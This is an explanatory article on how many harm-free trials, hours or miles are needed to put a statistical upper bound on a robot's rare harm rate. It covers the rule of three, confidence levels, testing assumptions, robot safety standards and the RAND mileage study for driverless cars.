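# How many failure-free trials are needed to bound a robot's rare harm rate

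## What does a run of trials without harm prove?

If a robot injures no one in testing, its makers have evidence about how often it will injure people in use, but not proof that it never will. Statisticians face a zero-numerator problem when they estimate the probability of an event that could happen but has not yet happened in the available data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives as standard examples a surgeon's still-perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. A short calculation gives the highest event rate that remains plausible after a given number of trials without the event. The same calculation applies to an *embodied agent*, an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space through a body.

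Suppose a company wants to sell a household robot controlled by a language model. The company tests the robot on 300 simulated tasks, such as carrying a hot pan across a kitchen where a child is playing, and the robot hurts nobody. Each task is a *trial*, a test episode with a defined start, a defined end and a verdict on whether harm occurred. A *harm event* is an outcome of a stated severity, such as an injury that needs medical care. The company has to choose the severity before it counts harm events, because a robot that sent nobody to hospital in 300 tasks may still have bumped into a dozen people.

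The *harm rate* is the expected number of harm events per unit of *exposure*, the amount of operation observed in testing, measured in tasks, hours or miles. A *failure-free record* is a period of testing with no harm events, such as 300 tasks completed without harm. Testers can use it to calculate an *upper confidence bound*, the highest harm rate still compatible with the record at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. For 300 tasks without harm, the bound is about 1%, or one harm event per 100 tasks. This is a weak result for a household robot, because at that rate a robot doing 20 tasks a day would cause harm about every five days.

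### From a clean record to a bound

If p is the harm rate per task, the robot completes one task without harm with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chances in another, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of n tasks in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. For 300 tasks, this gives the following figures.

| True harm rate per task | Chance of 300 tasks without harm |
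|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A robot that harms someone once in 1,000 tasks would come through the test clean about three times in four, so a clean result gives the company little reason to rule that rate out. A robot with a harm rate of 2% would almost never come through clean. The line between plausible and implausible rates has to go somewhere, and the 95% level puts it where the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

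(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 trials without harm, the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.994%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harm in all 300 trials would be less than one in twenty.

The formula is easy to get wrong. In a letter to a statistics journal (Browne and Eddings, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*), Browne remarked that few people outside statistics know the correct calculation, but the formula he printed had 0.95 in place of 0.05. Winkler corrected it in his reply. The misprint would give a bound of 0.017% for 300 tasks, which is 58 times too low.

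A familiar shortcut, the *rule of three*, puts the 95% upper bound on the event rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without an event. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is close to 3/n. The shortcut is always above the exact bound, so it errs on the cautious side. Browne calculated the error as 20% or more below nine trials, 7.8% at 20 trials and still over 2% at 80. At 300 trials it is 0.6%. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7) as a better shortcut for small samples. Winkler replied that people with so few observations should think harder about what else they know, and he warned against the "mindless, uncritical use of simple formulas". For robots, the choice between the exact formula and the shortcut hardly matters, because any useful test has hundreds of trials or more.

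The rule comes from medical statistics. Winkler and colleagues credit a short 1981 note by T. A. Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, restated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their endoscopic operations. They recommended it for more than 30 patients. Jovanovic and Levy (1997), in *A Look at the Rule of Three*, reviewed the derivation, asked how well the rule holds in small samples and proposed alternatives. Outside medicine, Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, uses the rule to decide how many objects an auditor must check to find out whether a given number of them are bad.

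### Hours in place of tasks

A robot that moves about a house or a hospital ward all day has no natural trials, so the sensible measure of its exposure is time. The bound for continuous operation comes from dividing T hours into n very short slices. If the harm rate is λ per hour, each slice has a probability of harm of λT/n, and the probability that no slice includes harm is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

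Hanley (2003) checks the Poisson approximation numerically in the course notes *The Poisson Distribution*. With 100 slices of time and a 1% chance of an event in each, the exact probability of no event is 0.366, and the approximation, e^(−1), is 0.368. For a rate of λ events per hour, the Poisson probability of no event in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T, so after 300 harm-free hours the 95% upper bound is about one harm event per 100 hours.

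The per-task and per-hour bounds agree as long as each is stated with its unit. If the household robot's 300 tasks took two minutes each, the company has observed ten hours of operation. The robot does 30 tasks an hour, so a bound of one harm event per 100 tasks equals 0.3 per hour. The per-task figure sounds safer, but a buyer who plans to run the robot all day should ask for the hourly one.

### Other confidence levels, and one or two harms

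The same derivation works for any confidence level. The company replaces 0.05 with the chance of error it will accept, which changes the 3 in the rule of three. The multiplier is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.69 at 50%.

The same reasoning covers a record with a few harms. After one harm event, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing one or none falls to 5%. If m is the expected number of harm events over the whole test, that chance is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which equals 0.05 when m is 4.74. For two harm events, the bracket becomes (1 + m + m²/2) and m is 6.30. The company divides the multipliers in the table by the number of trials or hours to get the bound. Hanley tabulates the values for 90%, 95% and 99%, and the 50% column follows from the same equations.

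| Harm events observed | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 3.89 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

With no harms in 300 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the household robot's harm rate is 1%. One harm raises it to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The first harm weakens the statistical claim less than one might expect, because 300 tasks without harm were never strong evidence of a very low rate.

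The confidence level has a larger effect on the bound. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) reports that people who test explosives use the formula 1 − 0.5^(1/n), which gives a bound at 50% confidence, when they have seen no failures in n trials. A robot maker using this formula could report a bound of 0.23% after 300 tasks without harm, less than a quarter of the 95% bound from the same tasks. A bound reported without its confidence level is therefore close to useless.

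Statistical software can also report a looser bound than expected. Many programs give a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no harm events, the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so only the 2.5% at the upper end remains. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, point out that the standard Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore wider than its label implies. The multiplier becomes 3.69, and the bound for 300 tasks becomes 1.2% instead of the one-sided 1.0%. Both figures are correct, but 1.2% is a 97.5% bound.

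### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses. Whatever a robot's true harm rate is, a company that follows the method will state a bound below that rate at most 5% of the time. For example, after 300 tasks without harm, the stated bound is 0.994%. This bound is wrong only if the true rate is higher, and a robot with a higher rate would complete 300 tasks without harm less than 5% of the time.

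*Another rule of three, this one in statistics*, from Decision Science News, tests the rule of three by simulating a production line. The program checked items one by one until it found a defect, counted the n good items before it, and recorded the interval from 0 to 3/n. It did this 10,000 times for each of three true defect rates (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%), and about 95% of the intervals contained the true rate. Stopping just before the first defect gives the longest run without a defect, and so the lowest bound. When the program stopped halfway to the first defect, 99.7% to 99.9% of the intervals contained the true rate.

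The probability that this particular robot's harm rate is below 1% depends on what sort of robots go into testing, which 300 tasks with one robot cannot establish, so the result does not mean that this probability is 95%. If a maker's robots all have a true harm rate of 1.1% and many laboratories test them for 300 tasks each, about 3.6% of the laboratories will see no harm. If those laboratories then announce a rate below 1%, they will all be wrong. If the robots all have a rate of 0.1% instead, about 74% of the laboratories will see no harm, and the same announcement will always be correct.

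Even specialists sometimes interpret confidence levels too loosely. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), an otherwise strict guide for engineers, explains a 95% confidence level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Stating such a chance requires a judgement, made before the test, about which harm rates are likely. Bayesian methods include that judgement.

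Another interpretation of the bound needs no such judgement. Eddings, in the second of the two letters, compares how probable the clean record is under different harm rates. At the exact 95% bound, the record is one-twentieth as probable as it would be for a harmless robot, so the evidence favours a harmless robot over one with any higher rate by more than 20 to 1. Eddings says that 8 and 32 are the usual choices for this ratio. For the household robot they give bounds of 0.69% and 1.1%. Both are close to the ordinary figure, so the choice of interpretation matters more than the numerical difference.

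### Neither zero nor the bound is the likely rate

A run of trials without harm does not prove that the risk is zero. Breitung and Maes open their paper with a June 2013 CBC broadcast in which one participant called the safety of a series of joints on a Canadian gas pipeline "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. An opponent answered that the risk could be very small but never zero. The first speaker's mistake is understandable, because the usual estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the number of trials, which is zero when there are no events. The textbook margin of error is calculated from that estimate, so it is also zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency-medicine journal, warns that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events.

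Winkler and colleagues retell an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, which is twelve times the known rate for the old agent. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time, and if it were twice as dangerous, 61% of the time. The report was therefore almost no help in choosing between the two. Similarly, a company that replaces a robot controller and sees no harm in a few hundred tasks has learned little about whether the new controller is safer than the old one.

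The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as the robot's probable harm rate. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record at the chosen confidence level, while the rate that best fits a clean record is zero. Anyone who needs a single estimate has to choose it by some other rule. Quigley and Revie compare several such rules and consider 3/n far too pessimistic for this purpose. For 300 clean tasks, their own proposal, 1/(2.5n), gives 0.13%, the explosives formula gives 0.23%, and 1/(n + 2), which assumes all rates were equally likely before the trials, gives 0.33%. The estimates differ by up to a factor of 2.5, and the record alone isn't enough to choose between them, but none is much more than a third of the 95% bound.

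Using the bound as an estimate can also make a danger look less likely than it is. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate gave a chance of about 2%, while using zero, the rate that best fitted the record, gave 100%. An estimate that also drew on expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3%, more than twice the figure from the bound.

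Adding bounds together causes a different problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on comparing medical interventions, notes that combining several rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level the rule intends. Suppose a robot's morning routine has one task in the kitchen, one in the bathroom and one on the stairs, and testers have seen 100 clean trials of each. Each task has a bound of 3%, and these add up to 9% for the routine. But the same 300 trials can also count as 100 clean runs of the whole routine, which gives a bound of 3%. The company should decide what its claim is about and calculate one bound for that.

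### The conditions behind the number

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the harm rate stays constant, the test conditions come up as they would in use, the testers detect every harm, and the robot does not change. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guide because developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from a product's operating history and get a safety level. In their experience, this generally fails because these requirements are not met.

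Trials are not independent when one affects the next or when many are near copies of one another, and a set of such trials provides less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For software, Ladkin and Littlewood require that the program return to a defined initial state after each use, or that the evaluators can recognise and exclude every occasion when it did not. They mention that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help it generate random numbers, so one session carries traces of the session before. A robot whose language model keeps notes from one task to the next has the same problem more obviously. Testers can clear the notes before each trial, but then they are testing the robot in a state in which nobody will use it.

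The overall harm rate can be constant even if some tasks are more dangerous than others. Hanley shows that counts from groups with different rates can be added together without invalidating the calculation, though an overall rate makes sense only for a known mix of groups. Differences between individual machines are a problem because a fleet's average rate can conceal a few units with a badly fitted arm or a faulty sensor, and those units can't be judged from a good unit's clean record. Hanley's notes include an example of such individual differences among 708 bus drivers in Northern Ireland, who had 1,623 accidents between them over three years. If all the drivers had been equally prone to accidents, about 72 would have had none, but 117 had none, and more drivers than expected had five or more.

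The bound also depends on the mix of tasks. If 270 of the household robot's 300 tasks involved tidying and only 30 involved hot liquids, the overall bound of 1% holds for homes with that same mix. For hot liquids alone, the company has 30 clean trials and a bound of 9.5%, which is more relevant to a family that mostly wants help with cooking. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use be identical to the one in the record, "not merely similar". Their example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The operating history contains no such combination, because nobody regards maintenance as ordinary use. A new customer whose inputs match the history except for that one combination will see regular failures.

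Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same objection to a developer who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, far more than the formula requires. Each run from start-up to shut-down is a long sequence of inputs that will almost certainly never occur again, and they cannot see how anyone would show that future use will match the logged use. A household robot could never meet this standard literally, since no two kitchens are alike. The workable version is to draw the test tasks at random from the robot's *operating profile*, the situations it meets in use and how often it meets each one. Even then, the profile may omit something nobody thought of. They describe a program whose developers were certain that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

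The formula assumes that testers notice every harm. If an automatic scorer catches only half of harm events, 300 tasks with no detected harm support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. If the simulator does not model a certain injury, such as a finger caught in a closing drawer, the test gives no bound on that injury however long it runs. Selective reporting also weakens the evidence. A robot with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without harm, so a team that starts again after every harm and publishes only the harm-free result has a better than even chance of getting a clean run within fourteen attempts.

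Finally, the trials all have to use the same version of the robot. A new version of the language model, a reworded instruction or a stronger gripper can each change the harm rate, and the formula can't be used to apply earlier trials to the altered robot. If the company changed the controller after task 150, only the 150 clean tasks since then count for the robot it plans to sell, which gives a bound of 2%.

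## How many harm-free hours or tasks does a given claim require?

The rule of three also gives the number of harm-free hours or tasks a claim requires. To claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below some figure, a company needs 3 divided by that figure. Choosing which rate to claim is harder. Injury statistics and engineering standards both include possible rates, but in units that are easy to confuse.

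### Injury rates at work

One candidate is the risk people already run in their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in private industry for 2025. Broadly, employers have to record a case when it needs more than first aid, so the severity is close to that of the household robot's harm event. The bureau counts a full-time worker as working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, so 100 workers put in 200,000 hours, and dividing the published rate by 200,000 gives cases per hour.

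The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths separately. Its *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, or 3.3 per 200 million hours worked.

| Benchmark (United States) | Published rate | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in warehousing and storage, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 workers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All recordable cases, private industry, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 workers | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
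| Cases with days away from work, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 workers | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All recordable cases, finance and insurance, 2025 | 0.3 per 100 workers | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Deaths, all workers, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 workers | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is one event per 100,000 hours. The private-industry average of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is one recordable case per 87,000 hours, or about 43 years of full-time work.

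These rates cover every cause of injury, including ladders and delivery vans. A robot that injured the person working beside it at the average rate would double that person's risk, so "as safe as an ordinary job" is a weak claim. To show that the robot adds no more than a tenth to the average risk, the maker has to claim a rate of at most about 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour.

The figures also cover people at work, whereas a household robot moves among toddlers and frail grandparents whom no employer has trained to keep clear of it. Suppose the robot is active for two hours a day and injures people at the average workplace rate. A single family would then have an injury about once every 119 years on average, but a regulator would look at the total across all homes, which would be about 840 injuries a year for 100,000 homes.

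### Whose hours, and which hours

The bureau counts hours of one person's work, while a robot maker naturally counts hours of one robot's operation. These differ whenever several people share a room with the robot. With three people in the kitchen, a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour leaves each person with a third of that risk, while a rate of 10⁻⁶ per person-hour would allow the robot three injuries per million hours of operation.

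The company also has to decide which hours to count. A household robot may be switched on all day, move for two hours and spend the other 22 on its charger. Counting every hour instead of only the hours of movement multiplies the exposure by 12 and divides the bound by 12, although the company has learned nothing more about how the robot handles a hot pan. Counting only hours of movement avoids this, but it misses harms that can happen while the robot is still, such as someone tripping over it at the top of a dark staircase.

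### The 10⁻⁶ in machinery standards

Engineers who build industrial robots already work to a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for a *safety function*, a part of the control system that keeps a hazard in check, such as by stopping the arm when it touches someone. This failure rate is not the robot's harm rate.

Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article from the robot maker Universal Robots, points out that a video of a robot arm stopping when it touches a balloon demonstrates sensitivity, the force it takes to stop the arm, but not how reliably the stop will work tomorrow. Engineers measure reliability as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which has to be below 10⁻⁶ for most industrial robot applications. In ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, this corresponds to performance level d (PL d) on a scale from a to e. In IEC 61508, the general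 standard for electronic safety systems, it corresponds to safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) on a scale from 1 to 4.

The limit applies to the whole function. If a light curtain detects a person and the robot's controller then stops the arm, their failure rates add. A curtain at 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a controller at 5 × 10⁻⁷ total 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit.

A dangerous failure of a safety function causes harm only if someone needs the function while it is broken. Suppose a protective stop fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nine times out of ten a technician finds the fault before anybody steps into the arm's path. The harm rate from this cause is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a robot whose safety functions all work can still pour boiling water into a cup that a child is holding, or leave a pan on a lit hob while it folds laundry. A protective stop reacts to contact or closeness, so it would not prevent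 either accident, because the robot is where it is meant to be. A robot with a PL d stop can therefore have a harm rate far above 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Engineers also reach the figure differently, by calculating it from the known failure rates of the parts, the way the parts are connected and the share of faults the controller can detect itself, so nobody has to run a stop circuit for 3 million hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, accept such calculations for hardware, where corrosion, fatigue and manufacturing variation cause the failures, but object to extending them to software, which has none of these mechanisms. A learned policy, the neural network that chooses the robot's movements, also has no parts with known failure rates.

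An annex to IEC 61508 lists how many failure-free hours would qualify software with an existing operating record for each safety integrity level (SIL). In the table as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, SIL 2 in continuous operation requires 30 million hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. The 95% figure is ten times the 3 million hours that the rule of three gives for a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, because SIL 2 covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and the annex uses the stricter end. For SIL 1, the reproduced table lists 3 million hours at 95% and 460,000 at 99%. The 99% figure must be an error, since higher confidence always takes more hours, and the pattern of the other rows gives 4.6 million.

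Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours can give 99% confidence that software has a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* overstates this as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. Software with a rate of exactly one failure per 100,000 hours would have only a 37% chance of running that long without one.

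Specialists disagree on whether software should have a failure rate at all. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no credit for such rates, while the IEC annex is advisory. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs. Those clean runs would support a bound of about 1 in 22,000, yet the next run would fail. The example is fair, but it violates the condition of a constant failure rate, which defenders of the method such as Ladkin and Littlewood also require. Specialists still disagree about how often anyone can show that real software meets this condition.

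### A simple guard for a complex controller

The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby also describes a design that reduces the testing a complex controller needs. Channel A does the work and is as complex as the work demands. Channel B is very simple, and its job is to put the machine into a safe state when channel A fails dangerously. If P_A is the probability that A fails, P_B the probability that B contains any flaw, and C the probability of an error that defeats both, such as a misunderstood requirement, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most:

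C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

The chapter's example uses 10⁻³ for both P_A and P_B, and sets C at 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that British nuclear assessors will accept for shared faults. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a robot, the learned policy would be channel A and a simple monitor would be channel B. Testers could support 10⁻³ for the policy with thousands of trials, whereas supporting 10⁻⁵ directly would take hundreds of thousands.

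However, about nine-tenths of the final figure is C, which comes from the assessors' judgement, not from any test. The design also assumes that the machine always detects when channel A has failed dangerously and always has a safe state available. An industrial arm can just stop, but a household robot that stops while holding a hot pan over a child is not in a safe state, and a two-legged robot that cuts its own power falls over.

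### What the current standards require

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required PL d for safety-related control functions, together with a "category 3" structure, in which a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, the February 2025 edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each function. The default is still PL d for a protective stop and for the function that holds an arm to 250 mm per second in reduced-speed mode, but it is PL c for an emergency stop. Designers may depart from a default if they do a fuller risk assessment.

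The new edition also creates a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. These "Class I" robots usually need only PL b, which allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour under ISO 13849-1. The main changes listed in the foreword to Part 1 include a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert (ISO, 2025).

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, described a route to SIL 2 without the duplicated structure, provided the dangerous-failure rate stayed below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. KEBA's safety product manager wondered whether this would lead to robots with a single safety channel. The published standard has been harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

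None of this applies to a robot in a family kitchen, because ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Part 1 does not cover service robots or household consumer products, and Part 2 does not cover the mobility of robots mounted on moving platforms.

The standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Its replacement, which covers personal and commercial robots, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO's summary of the draft mentions functional safety and physical contact between people and robots but gives no target harm rate. A separate ISO project on requirements common to industrial and service robots was a working draft in April 2026.

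These documents don't fully cover humanoids. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, on ISO's plans for humanoid safety, reports on a talk by Carole Franklin, head of standards development at the American trade association A3. She described ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively and may fall if they lose power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and they plan to publish it around May 2028.

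China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and call for one-armed grasps to succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with soft or fragile ones. These grasp rates measure competence, and a robot's harm rate also depends on how many of its failures cause harm, for example by leaving broken glass near bare feet. A robot that only just meets the 85% mark fails with 15 of every 100 soft or fragile objects, and the newspaper's account mentions no limit on how many of those failures may be harmful.

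Research on humanoid robots has also been slow to take up the key safety standards, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. A maker of household robots therefore has a well-established limit on how often a stop function may fail, but has to choose its own limit for injuries.

### Hours and fleet time

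The table gives the exposure needed for a range of claims at 95% confidence, assuming no harm event during the test. One robot running nonstop accumulates 8,760 hours a year, and 100 robots accumulate 2,400 hours a day, or 876,000 hours a year.

| Claimed harm rate per hour | Harm-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running nonstop | Robots needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 12.5 days | about 4 |
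| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days | about 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years | about 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years | about 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | about 340 years | about 34,000 |

Claiming a harm rate ten times lower requires ten times as much harm-free testing. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only about 54% to the hours.

The number of harm-free hours required varies widely with the workplace benchmark. A company needs about 136,000 hours, or 57 days with 100 robots, to support a claim that its robot causes injuries at a lower rate than American warehousing. To show a rate below the average for all recordable cases, it needs about 260,000 hours, or 109 days. To show that the robot adds no more than a tenth to the average worker's risk, it needs 2.6 million hours, or about three years. It would need about 182 million hours without a death, or more than two centuries,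 to show that the robot causes deaths at a lower rate than work in general.

The calendar times are also optimistic. Robots have to recharge, they break down, and they sit idle while someone tidies the test kitchen. If each one works eight hours a day, a 10⁻⁶ claim takes more than ten years instead of 3.4.

In the formula, 100 robots running for 12.5 days count the same as one robot running for 3.4 years. Daniels and Tudor object that these are different experiments in practice, because running a million copies of a program for an hour each provides no assurance about its second hour. Their example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have 35,040 failure-free hours by the end of 28 February 2020, enough for a bound slightly below 10⁻⁴, and it would fail the next day. A hundred robots tested for 12.5 days in June would have nearly as many hours,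 but the test would not include 29 February. Their joints and batteries would also be nearly new, and their memories almost empty. The company needs some robots with long individual histories as well as a large total number of hours.

### Thirty thousand tasks in a home

Suppose the company wants to advertise that its household robot causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The rule of three gives 30,000 harm-free tasks, and the exact formula gives 29,956. If a task takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, the whole test takes 1,000 hours, or ten hours if 100 robots share the work.

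The test is feasible because the claim is weak. A robot at the claimed limit of one harm event in 10,000 tasks would harm somebody about every 200 days in a home that gives it 50 tasks a day. Across 1,000 such homes, that would be about five harm events a day. At 30 tasks an hour, the limit is 3 × 10⁻³ harm events per hour of activity, about 260 times the average rate of recordable cases at work.

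To promise no more than one harm event per home in ten years, at 50 tasks a day, the company would have to claim a rate below 1 in 182,500 tasks. Supporting that claim would take about 547,000 harm-free tasks. Showing that the robot's hourly harm rate is no higher than the workplace average would take about 7.8 million.

The same 30,000 appears in the IEC annex as the number of failure-free demands that meets its 95% figure for SIL 3, the second-highest level, in low-demand operation. This mode is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. With one demand a year, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 means one failure every 10,000 years on average. For a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, the same probability per task means a failure about every seven months.

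### A good robot can fail the test

The table gives the minimum hours that can support each claim, but a robot that only just satisfies the claim will almost certainly fail a test of that length. If the true harm rate is a fraction r of the claimed rate, the minimum test will produce 3r harm events on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3r), or 0.05^r.

A robot whose true harm rate equals the claimed rate has a 5% chance of passing, because the test is set at 95% confidence. A robot with half the claimed rate passes only 22% of the time, even though it meets the claim. The chance rises to 47% at a quarter of the claimed rate and 74% at a tenth. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 13 times lower than the claim, and for a 95% chance, 58 times lower. To have an 80% chance of passing a 3.4-year test for a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a company therefore needs a robot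 that harms people less than once in 13 million hours. The company doesn't know the robot's true rate before testing.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence against the robot. The company can make the test fairer by running it longer and deciding beforehand to allow a few harm events. The table below shows the longer tests for a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour, using multipliers of 4.74 for one event and 6.30 for two.

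| Harm events allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a robot with half the claimed rate passes | How far below the claim the true rate must be for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 13 times |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 5.8 times |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 4.1 times |
| 12 | 19.4 million | 82% | 2.0 times |

Allowing one harm event is worthwhile because it more than halves the safety margin the robot needs while adding 58% to the test hours. Giving a robot with half the claimed harm rate a good chance of passing takes six and a half times the minimum hours, or 22 years with 100 robots. Such a robot would be expected to injure about ten people during the test. If the test takes place in real homes, those people would be customers or volunteers, so a company with an ethics board may prefer to build a much safer robot and run the shorter test.

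The company has to fix the number of allowed harm events before the test begins. Suppose it plans a zero-harm test of 3 million hours, sees one injury, and then decides to continue to 4.7 million hours and use the rule that allows one injury. A robot exactly at the claimed rate now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% and lowers the test's confidence from 95% to about 92%.

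Repairs cause a similar problem. Daniels and Tudor write that testing has to start again after any failure. The multipliers allow for a few failures, but a company whose robot scalds someone will change the robot, and the hours before the change no longer count toward the claim.

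## What did the mileage argument for driverless cars show, and how has it held up?

The best-known calculation of how much harm-free operation a robot needs is about driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a driverless car would have to travel before people could conclude it was as safe as a human driver. At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became the company Waymo, had 55 cars. They had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. Researchers who compared this record with human driving could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths because the cars had driven too few miles.

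Kalra and Paddock compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### Three mileage calculations

The test is shortest if no deaths occur. For that case, Kalra and Paddock used the exact formula behind the rule of three, with miles in place of tasks. By this formula, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

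A death-free test shows only that the rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or 96, so the test would have to continue until 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

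Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still, unless they are much better. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the lower rate of the cars, the distance is:

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, the result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Over that distance the cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124. The study's other figure for the same improvement, 5 billion miles and 225 years, leaves out z₂, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only half the time. For a 5% improvement the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

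Most people who cite the study quote the figures for deaths. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
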